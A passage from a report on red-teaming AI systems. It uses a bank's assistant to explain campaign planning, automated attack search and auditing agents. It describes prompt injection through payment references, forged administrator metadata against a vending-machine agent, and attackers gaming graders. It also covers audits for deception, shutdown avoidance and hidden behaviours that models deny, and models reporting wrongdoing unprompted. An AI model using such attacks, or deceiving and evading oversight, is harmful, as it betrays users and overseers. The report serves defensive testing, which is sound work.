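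Gray Swan began a bigger contest on the same kind of attack in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November, so developers would have little opportunity to train on them beforehand. The company also runs private contests in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements. These would suit a bank better than a public contest.

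Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A contest that finds few violations could therefore reflect a shortage of good attackers as well as a better model.

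Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, uses attacks from 19 such contests. An attack adapted to one model becomes a static attack when a benchmark reuses it on a later one, so the benchmark cannot replace a new contest.

### The decisions, in order

In a 2025 guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), an organisation sets its budget and chooses outside contractors before it studies the target system. For a campaign against one constraint, it makes more sense to start by choosing which attacker to simulate, because that choice affects what the testers need and how much they will cost.

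The attacker might be anyone from a curious customer to a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes matching a red team's resources to those of the attacker it imitates. To imitate a well-funded state, testers would get insider credentials and full knowledge of the system. The bank has more reason to worry about a fraudster with an account, or someone trying to find a former partner. The bank should write down what each of these attackers wants, knows and can change.

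*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives a short example of such a description. The attacker can only send chat messages, but may switch languages, continue over several turns and respond to refusals. An attack succeeds only if a planted secret appears exactly in the model's response. The description also lists what the study leaves out, such as instructions hidden in a tool's results. An exact match is easy to score, but the bank's rule also forbids hints and partial disclosures, so the bank's testers would need a judge as well.

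The next decision is how much access to give the testers. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With outputs only, testers see what the model writes and can use human attackers, automated search or reinforcement learning.
- With output probabilities, they also see how likely the model was to produce each possible token, so they can tell whether a failed attack came close.
- With the model's weights, which are its parameters, they can examine its internal activity and use gradient-based attacks.

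The bank can do much of its red-teaming with only the model's outputs. Access to the weights is less useful than it may seem, because Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

Testers can be given more information than a real attacker would have without being allowed to do more than that attacker could. Wallace and colleagues sometimes let their attacking model see the target's whole run, often with token probabilities, but it could change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. Their software usually inserted the attack at a fixed point, so the model could not edit anything an outsider could never touch. The bank can likewise save time by showing its testers the system prompt and tool logs, provided they confirm each leak using only actions available to a customer.

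The budget should specify both working hours and queries to the model. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but its results varied widely between runs. Several short runs from different starting points may therefore find more violations than a single long run.

Who attacks the model matters at least as much as how many hours they spend. The engineers who wrote the training examples should not be the only attackers, since they are likely to overlook the same things they missed before. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts. The bank could use fraud investigators, who know how criminals talk to call-centre staff, alongside specialists in prompt injection. Technical training is not essential. Kahn reports that the best performer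 on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

The bank must also decide in advance when to stop, which it can do by setting a fixed amount of effort for each target. If it continued until the testers found nothing new, the campaign might go on indefinitely, because in Dziemian and colleagues' contest the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. If the testers stopped at the first leak, the engineers would learn about only one weakness. Fixing the effort also prevents the team from stopping early when it likes the result. If nobody finds a leak, the bank knows how much effort went into the search and therefore how much it can conclude.

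Finally, the testers need a way to reproduce and record what they find. Many of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran failed on the same model they had originally succeeded against, so the bank should repeat each successful attack in fresh sessions and record how often it works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving the agent's tool calls and memory operations along with its final answer, and making each discovered attack an automated test for later versions. OWASP, an open security project, also emphasises reproducible findings in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026).

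Human checks of flagged transcripts matter here too. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. Near-copies can also inflate the number of successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successes may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so they counted the 63 versions of the simulation attack separately. The bank should group its findings by method and goal, and keep the failed attempts too.

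### A plan for the bank's assistant

The bank's plan could fit on one page. All its figures are illustrative.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Rule | The written rule against disclosing one customer's data to another |
| System | The final version of the assistant, with a test database of invented customers |
| Attacker | A customer with an ordinary account who knows the victim's name and account number |
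| Reach | Chat messages, uploaded files and payments; no access to the bank's records |
| Access | Outputs, system prompt and tool logs, with each leak confirmed from outputs alone |
| Testers | Two fraud investigators, two prompt-injection specialists and two Welsh speakers |
| Effort | 300 hours: 40 for each of six targets and 60 for open-ended search |
| Stopping | When the hours run out, even if the testers have already found leaks |
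| Records | Every attempt, its full transcript and tool calls, the time spent, and ten reruns of each leak |

The engineers derive the targets by listing what the training examples have in common and what they lack:

| Training examples | Hypothesis | What the testers try to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Every forbidden request names the other customer | The assistant reacts to names, not to who owns the data | A balance, using only an account number |
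| None asks for a file | The assistant applies the rule only to its replies | Another customer's records in a spreadsheet |
| The few in Welsh are all harmless | The rule is weaker in Welsh | An address, asking in Welsh |
| Each attack uses a single method | Methods that fail separately work together | An address, by combining role play with a false claim to hold a joint account |
| None has instructions in a payment reference | The assistant trusts any text in the bank's records | A balance, after the attacker sends himself a payment with instructions in the reference |
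| Many use role play in English | None; this target is for comparison | A balance, through role play in English |

The comparison target shows whether gaps in the training data are the problem. If the testers find violations as quickly with familiar role play as they do elsewhere, the constraint is weak in general, and filling those gaps will not be enough.

Differences in the testers' skill could distort this comparison. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by randomly assigning each contractor to a classifier every working day, without saying which one. The bank can't hide the target from its testers, but it can rotate them between targets. Only two testers speak Welsh, so they should also try to obtain the same addresses in English. Otherwise, a difference in results between the languages might only reflect the testers' skill.

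## Using models to search for violations

The bank's six testers might try a few thousand inputs in their 300 hours, while software that uses a language model to write attacks can try that many in a day. Most automated red teaming follows the loop that Nasr and colleagues used, in which an attacker proposes inputs and revises them based on their scores.

### An early large-scale search

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions for the chatbot, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. In the simplest version, the researchers prompted the second copy for questions to ask someone and collected half a million. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them, which gave the researchers over 18,000 failures without anyone writing test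 questions by hand.

They then tried to raise the success rate by showing the attacker its earlier successes, by fine-tuning it on them, and by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the attacker repeated one type of question that worked. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's wording lowered the success rate but kept more variety. The questions were then about as effective and varied as those that paid people had written for an earlier dataset.

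The people and the models still produced different kinds of questions. The people wrote offensive questions 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the simplest automated method and at most 19% for reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using automated search alongside manual testing. They also warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole types of failure.

### Four ways to choose the next attack

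In independent sampling, the attacker writes many separate attacks and keeps those that work. The attempts can all run at once, and because none depends on another, they give a fair estimate of how often this attacker succeeds. However, the attacker can't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

In sequential refinement, the attacker reads the target's response to each attempt before writing the next. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same attacking model and the same number of queries. Refinement succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with more queries. Refinement also makes new attacks possible. For example, GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, learned to work out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with each query.

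Refinement can get stuck improving an unpromising idea. Evolutionary search reduces this risk by keeping a varied pool of earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues used such a search against published defences. It sorted attacks into cells by length and diversity and kept only the best in each cell, so a long attack never displaced a short one. It then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a mix of the best attempts and random ones, from which the model wrote eight new candidates. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass-or-fail score would give the search nothing to improve on before its first success.

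This search covered encodings, several languages, unusual formats and text disguised as system logs, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. They also doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much, because a simpler one did worse in only a few settings.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's parameters, so what it learns on one task can help it on the next. Training takes a lot of compute, and the attacker can end up repeating one successful trick, as it did with Gopher.

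### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. It started from GPT-5.5. Each round had five steps:

1. The software picked a task, such as researching a question on the web, and a defending model to carry it out.
2. It chose a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text and gave GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send out a secret key.
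3. GPT-Red tried drafts on the defender, read the results and submitted one final attack.
4. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules, for example by being too long or in the wrong format. A rejected attack earned no reward.
5. The defender resumed its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender earned one if it resisted and finished the task. The algorithm then updated both models.

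The defender had to finish its task because otherwise it could have earned full marks by refusing to do anything. The checks in step 4 mattered because an attacker can also earn rewards by cheating. During training on jailbreaks, the software rejected requests that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation.

Even so, OpenAI's attacking models often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the target's instructions banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the reply as a violation. An attacker could fool the bank's judge in a similar way by typing another customer's account number and getting the assistant to repeat it. The judge might flag a leak even though the assistant had revealed nothing new.

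In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues prevented this by using many defenders with different strengths. An attack that beats one defender may fail against the next, so GPT-Red had to probe each one for its own weaknesses. To check this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks found for each one on the other eight, where many of them failed.

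When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the model it practised on but did worse against others. When they used self-play to train the defender as well, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender.

### GPT-Red's results

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 prompt-injection contest, which GPT-Red had not been trained on. They removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people without practice on the target, and considerably better with it. GPT-Red did best, with a much higher average success rate than the human attackers.

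The researchers caution that this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack it does not consider. Here GPT-Red only had to write attacks for situations someone else had designed. Nasr and colleagues also warn that averages from an open contest can understate what skilled people achieve, since many entrants are inexperienced.

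A second test used a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three. Its attack on the real agent used forged metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that an attacker can practise on an imitation of the bank's assistant, where a limit on suspicious messages would not stop it.

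The third test used ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red could choose the order of the tasks and apply what it learned on one to the next. GPT-5.5, using the same software, made similar progress on the easier tasks but then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Each attacker had three runs. The result is some evidence that training helped with harder tasks, but there were too few tasks and runs to measure reliably how much.

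GPT-Red had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages, so it would be a less convincing test of whether the bank's assistant leaks data in response to small questions over a long conversation.

### Counting distinct attacks

A search that finds 900 versions of one attack has found only one weakness. If engineers train the model on those 900 versions, they may fix that weakness and leave others untouched. Red teams therefore need to measure how varied the successful attacks are, as well as how often attacks succeed.

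*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by having each write 1,024 attacks on a small Qwen model. An attack succeeded if a safety classifier gave the model's responses an average toxicity score above 0.5. The researchers then used embeddings to group successful attacks with similar meanings. Standard reinforcement learning succeeded 91.7% of the time, but its successful attacks fell into only three groups. The researchers' own method succeeded 92.6% of the time, and its successful attacks fell into 134 groups.

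Standard reinforcement learning trains an attacker to maximise its average reward, so the attacker does best by repeating its most successful attack. Kwon and colleagues instead train it to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack earns 0.9 and another earns 0.3, the attacker should write the first three times as often, but it should still write the second. For a pair of attacks *y*₁ and *y*₂, with probabilities *π* and rewards *R*, the training minimises:

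(log[*π*(*y*₁) / *π*(*y*₂)] − log[*R*(*y*₁) / *R*(*y*₂)])²

The training loss compares two attacks at a time, and it is zero when their probabilities are in the same ratio as their rewards. Earlier versions of the method, called GFlowNets, had to estimate the total reward of all possible attacks, which made training unstable. Comparing pairs avoids that estimate. The method also needs a filter for nonsense, because the classifier gives meaningless text a modest toxicity score. Without the filter, the attacker learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks.

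The number of distinct attacks depends on how many attacks the search method writes and on how similar two attacks must be to count as one. Comparing search methods is fair only if both are the same for each. Grouping attacks by meaning can also mislead, because the same trick applied to a balance, an address and a loan could count as three attacks. This is another reason for the bank to group its leaks by the trick used.

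### Testing one method's defence against another method's attacks

The cross-attack test shows whether variety makes a practical difference. Kwon and colleagues took the attacks that one method had found and trained the target to refuse them. They then attacked the trained model with each of the other methods. This applies the idea of leave-one-group-out testing, with red-teaming methods as the groups. The table shows attack success rates:

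| Attack method | Original model | After training on GFlowNet attacks | After training on Jailbreak-R1 attacks | After training on Rainbow Teaming attacks | After training on Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

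Each of the four models was trained against one attack method, and that method then succeeded against it less than 5% of the time. Testing each model with only that method would have missed a weakness in the one trained on Rainbow Teaming, which fills a fixed grid of styles and topics. Stable-GFlowNet attacks still succeeded against that model 83.2% of the time. Training on Stable-GFlowNet's more varied attacks protected the model against all four methods.

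The target model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and some results varied widely across the three trials. The two GFlowNet methods were trained against this target, but Jailbreak-R1 was not. When Kwon and colleagues tried the Stable-GFlowNet attacks on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, only about 15% succeeded, so a varied set of attacks found on one model may not cover another model's weaknesses.

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four models. They collected successful attacks from three red-teaming methods, then used automated research to look for the best way to train each model on them. The final test included X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several messages and was not used in the training. Its average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, so some of the resistance carried over to a new method. X-Teaming's lowest success rate against the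 frontier models they tested was 56.7%, for GPT-5.6-Luna.

### Attackers that pursue new goals

Most attacking models train with a general safety classifier as the judge, so they learn to elicit outputs such as insults and criminal advice. Such a classifier would probably not flag a polite message that contained Maria's balance. The bank needs an attacker that can take a new goal in plain English and work out how to pursue it.

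Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained Qwen3 8B to search for violations. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request and wrote a scoring guide. A judge used the guide to reward successful attacks. The researchers then gave the attacker goals it had not trained on and scored the results with separate detection programs.

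On familiar goals, the trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the original Qwen model. On unseen goals, the rates were 29% and 21%. Training therefore helped with unseen goals too, but far less, although the two pairs of rates aren't directly comparable because a language model judged the familiar goals and the detection programs judged the unseen ones. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on unseen goals, but choosing it for that reason would mean using the test to select a model.

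The attacker's success on some unseen goals peaked early in training, while its performance on familiar goals continued to improve, which suggests that it was starting to specialise. On average, its successful attacks were also slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

On some unseen goals, neither attacker ever succeeded, because the larger model had changed the goal while writing the examples. The attackers therefore pursued something the detection program did not check for. The bank can avoid this by reading the generated examples before it starts a search. If the goal is to obtain another customer's balance, an example about the attacker's own balance would waste every query based on it.

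### Auditing agents

Some violations occur during ordinary requests. Suppose a customer sends her rent to the wrong person and asks the bank's assistant to get it back. The assistant might access the recipient's account, contact him without permission, and tell her it had done neither. A test that only checks whether the assistant refuses forbidden requests would miss this, because the customer never made one.

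Auditing agents create situations like this and observe what the target does. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and used it to test 14 frontier models, with 111 short descriptions of situations to investigate. The tests covered behaviour such as deceiving users, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools.

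Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains how an audit works. A person writes a description, called a seed instruction, and gives it to an auditing model. The auditor writes the target model's system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tool calls, so no real code runs. It can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else, which removes the abandoned part from the target's record but not from its own. If the bank's assistant refused to open the recipient's account, the auditor could go back and make the customer sound more desperate.

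When the conversation ends, a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10 for each kind of behaviour and cites the messages that support the score. The judge also rates the audit itself, for example on whether the auditor carried out the scenario properly. A low score for deception means little if the conversation kept repeating itself without progressing.

An audit can also help explain a behaviour. Anthropic gave models routine office tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report it without being asked. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models tried to report wrongdoing less often when the system prompt gave them less autonomy or when the company's leaders were not involved. Some models reported even harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. The bank could compare an assistant told to resolve problems independently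 with one told to ask first.

### What auditing agents miss

An auditor mostly explores the situations that its seed instructions describe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them. An investigating agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent had only ordinary chat, and in 30.9% when it also had summaries of Petri audits.

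Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's original seed instructions, which mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage. The summaries still helped the agent recognise some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which it recognised in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. The best tool they tried, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete, raised overall success to 58%. The bank should therefore write its own seed instructions and use an auditor alongside other methods.

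Another limitation is that Petri invents tool results. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditor that works with real coding agents, whose commands actually run. On a scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.1 with this auditor and 13.0 with Petri. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditing model made almost no difference. ANCHOR's auditor was also specially trained for the job, so the comparison doesn't show that real tools caused the gap.

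Short audits can give different results from long ones. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on differently filtered data. Compared with no filtering, one filtering method appeared to reduce concerning behaviour slightly in audits of up to 30 turns but to increase it slightly in audits of up to ten. The differences were about 0.05 points or less on a ten-point scale, so a developer should not choose between models based on such a small gap at a single audit length.

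A target may also behave well only because it misses the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that some models overlooked planted opportunities that had been made less obvious. The bank should check that its assistant read the planted information before counting the audit as a pass. Artificial scenarios also cause problems. Testers can reduce these problems by giving the auditor real code and system prompts, as Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger did in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), or by continuing real transcripts, as in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026).

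### Dividing the budget between people and models

In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 of 15 professional red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not depend on them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes automating some activities, having people do others with AI assistance, and reserving the rest for people alone.

A reasonable rule for the bank is to spend half its budget on people and half on automated search, with people working both before and after the search. The equal shares are a judgement, but there are good reasons for the order. As an illustration, suppose the 300 hours of testing cost £24,000 and the bank has another £24,000 for search:

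| Stage | Budget | Work |
|---|---|---|
| People explore | 150 hours | 60 hours of open-ended search and 15 on each of the six targets |
| Models search | £24,000 | £4,000 on each target, including setup and human checks of flagged transcripts |
| People return | 150 hours | 25 hours on each target |

People test first because they are more likely than a search to think of a new kind of attack. The search can then produce many variations of it. For example, the fraud investigators might discover that the assistant trusts anybody who sounds like a branch manager. The search could then try the same attack in Welsh, in an uploaded file and over several messages, at a lower cost per attempt than human testing.

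Human testers work after the automated search because a search that finds no violations may have missed some. When Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with automated search, the humans succeeded in every case where the search had failed. The testers can read the search's most promising failed attempts and continue from there.

The bank should adjust how it splits the money between searches and testers according to how reliably it can judge each kind of leak. A search for account numbers can run with little supervision, so it should get more of the money. A search for hints about a customer's finances would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and people would have to read most of the results anyway, so the bank should give more of that work to its testers from the start.

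## How much a clean result proves

Suppose the bank sends 520 test prompts to its finished assistant and finds no leaks. The true leak rate may still be above zero. An assistant that leaks in one conversation in a thousand would pass all 520 prompts more often than not.

### The rule of three

If the assistant leaks with probability *p* on each prompt, it handles one prompt safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the prompts are independent, the probability that it handles all *n* of them safely is:

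P(no leaks) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 520, the chance of a clean result is 59.4%. A bank that released every assistant with a clean result would therefore release this one about six times in ten. Kaur calls this mistake false certification.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the leak rate. The bank looks for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, so it sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

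*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, because an operation can carry risk even if no patient in the sample had complications.

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the bank handles a million comparable conversations, its clean result is still compatible with about 5,700 leaks, though the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. At any rate above the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test.

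The calculation assumes that the judge catches every leak. If it misses 20% of them, as it did on the bank's labelled transcripts, the bound rises to 0.72%.

Published evaluations often report zero violations without giving an upper bound on the true violation rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation that found none in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 930.

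The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, as Kaur calculates:

| True leak rate | Chance of no leaks in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. A clean result on suites of this size can rule out common failures but not rare ones.

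Comparing two versions takes more prompts than checking one. The bank would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new version had halved a leak rate of 1%.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Test sets usually contain groups of prompts that share a template. If the assistant resists one prompt in a group, it will probably resist the rest, so each additional prompt provides less information than an unrelated one would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

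design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

effective sample size = *n* / design effect

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. *ρ* is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

Suppose the bank's engineers wrote 52 templates and made ten prompts from each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 520 prompts provide as much information as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If *ρ* were 1, the bank would in effect have only 52 prompts, and the bound would be 5.6%.

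Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation, and that the effective sample size should not go into the exact formula for the bound. A better method is to model the dependence directly with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the leak rate varies between templates. In this example, that method gives a bound of 0.82%. The bank can't estimate *ρ* from a clean test, because every result is the same. It would have to use results from an earlier version that leaked, or assume a cautiously high value.

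Several responses to the same prompt also form a group. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

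One clean response is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because the model may respond harmfully when sampled again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With randomness switched off, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. Some of this increase could come from judging errors, which add up over so many samples.

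### Why a campaign counts as one trial

An adaptive attacker reads each response before writing the next prompt, so the prompts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial requires a different tester, or a search with a new random seed, to start again without any information from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators who misuse these formulas to their own advantage are most likely to do so by counting every prompt as a trial.

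The bank's six testers share their findings, so their 300 hours amount to one trial. If they found no leaks, the exact formula with *n* = 1 would give an upper bound of 95%. Campaigns like this one might succeed 95% of the time, and the bank could have happened to see one that failed. If the testers had worked as three separate pairs, the bound would be 63%. Automated searches are easier to repeat, and 20 clean searches from separate starting points would lower the bound to 14%, although all 20 would miss any leaks the attacking model is unable to find. These bounds apply to the success rate of campaigns, not to how often the assistant leaks to ordinary customers.

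A longer campaign is still more informative than a short one because the extra prompts make it more likely to find a leak if one exists, but it still counts as a single trial.

### Weighing a clean result against one failure

An upper bound doesn't tell the bank how far a clean result should change its mind. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose the assistant has either an elevated leak rate *p*ᵤ or an acceptable one *p*ₛ. Then:

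likelihood ratio = P(result if the rate is elevated) / P(result if the rate is acceptable)

As in the example of the 100 candidate assistants, multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

For a clean result, the ratio is [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ. For exactly one leak, it is (*p*ᵤ / *p*ₛ) × [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 520 prompts, the formulas change the odds by these factors:

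| Elevated and acceptable rates | No leaks | Exactly one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 in favour of acceptable | 6.8 in favour of acceptable |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 in favour of acceptable | 1.2 in favour of elevated |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 in favour of acceptable | 1.5 in favour of elevated |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 in favour of acceptable | 1.9 in favour of elevated |

When failures are rare, a clean result provides almost no evidence, because even an assistant with the elevated rate would probably produce one. A single leak is then stronger evidence, with a factor that approaches 2, the ratio between the two rates. The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about ln 2 / *n*, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger.

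Kaur concludes that at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one leak, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the acceptable rate. An assistant that leaks 1% of the time should produce about five leaks in 520 prompts, so a single leak is fewer than expected. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean result providing stronger evidence, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

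Both hypotheses also allow for some leaks. If the bank claims that its assistant never leaks, one confirmed leak disproves that, however many other results are clean. Confirmation matters because *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the apparent jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose releasing a leaky assistant would cost the bank 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the bank considers the two hypotheses equally likely before the test. It should then release the assistant only if the odds of an elevated rate fall to 1 in 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

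If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't double the odds that the model's failure rate is acceptable when the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

### Checking that the test can find a leak

The likelihood ratio also works for red-team campaigns. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks a model with an unacceptable weakness, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable model. After *n* independent campaigns that find nothing, the ratio is [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ. Kaur illustrates it with invented success rates:

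| Procedure | Success on unacceptable models (*q*₁) | Success on acceptable models (*q*₀) | Change in odds after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 1.3 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 (no change) |

One campaign that separates the two kinds of model well provides as much evidence as about 4,400 of the fixed prompts, and more evidence than five campaigns that separate them badly. All the campaigns in the table have the same 90% success rate on unacceptable models, so the bank can't judge from this rate alone how much a clean result proves.

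A campaign can have a high success rate on acceptable models if its testers have powers that no real attacker has. For example, if the bank's testers could edit its internal records, they might get almost any assistant to leak. A failed attempt would then be due more to bad luck than to the quality of the assistant.

To estimate *q*₁, the bank needs a positive control, a model it knows breaks the constraint. It could use the early version of the assistant that leaked often, or train a copy to leak when a request contains an account number but no name. It would then give this model to testers without telling them which version it was, and record how often their campaigns found the leak. If they never found it, their failure to find leaks in the real assistant would be very weak evidence that it doesn't leak. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost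 never report how often their tests catch them.

The leak in the control should be about as hard to find as the failure the bank is worried about. An assistant that gives Maria's balance to anyone who asks would produce a very high *q*₁, but it would not show whether the testers could find a subtler leak. Estimating *q*₁ also takes more than a handful of campaigns. If four out of five found the leak, the 95% confidence interval for *q*₁ would run from 28% to over 99%.

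Estimating *q*₀ is harder because the bank needs a model it knows to be acceptable. When there isn't one, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*₀, which gives a cautious answer. If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is at most 50%, one clean campaign would change the odds by a factor of at least 5.

The mathematics behind these results is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the rule of three has been in the medical literature since 1983. The conclusions depend more on the inputs. Kaur assumed the harm rates used to assess the public test suites, because developers publish few real ones, and the formulas require approximately independent trials. Adaptive search may find rare failures with far fewer attempts than random testing, which would make Kaur's limit on rare failures too pessimistic. A control gives too high a value for *q*₁ if the real assistant behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

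### From test prompts to real requests

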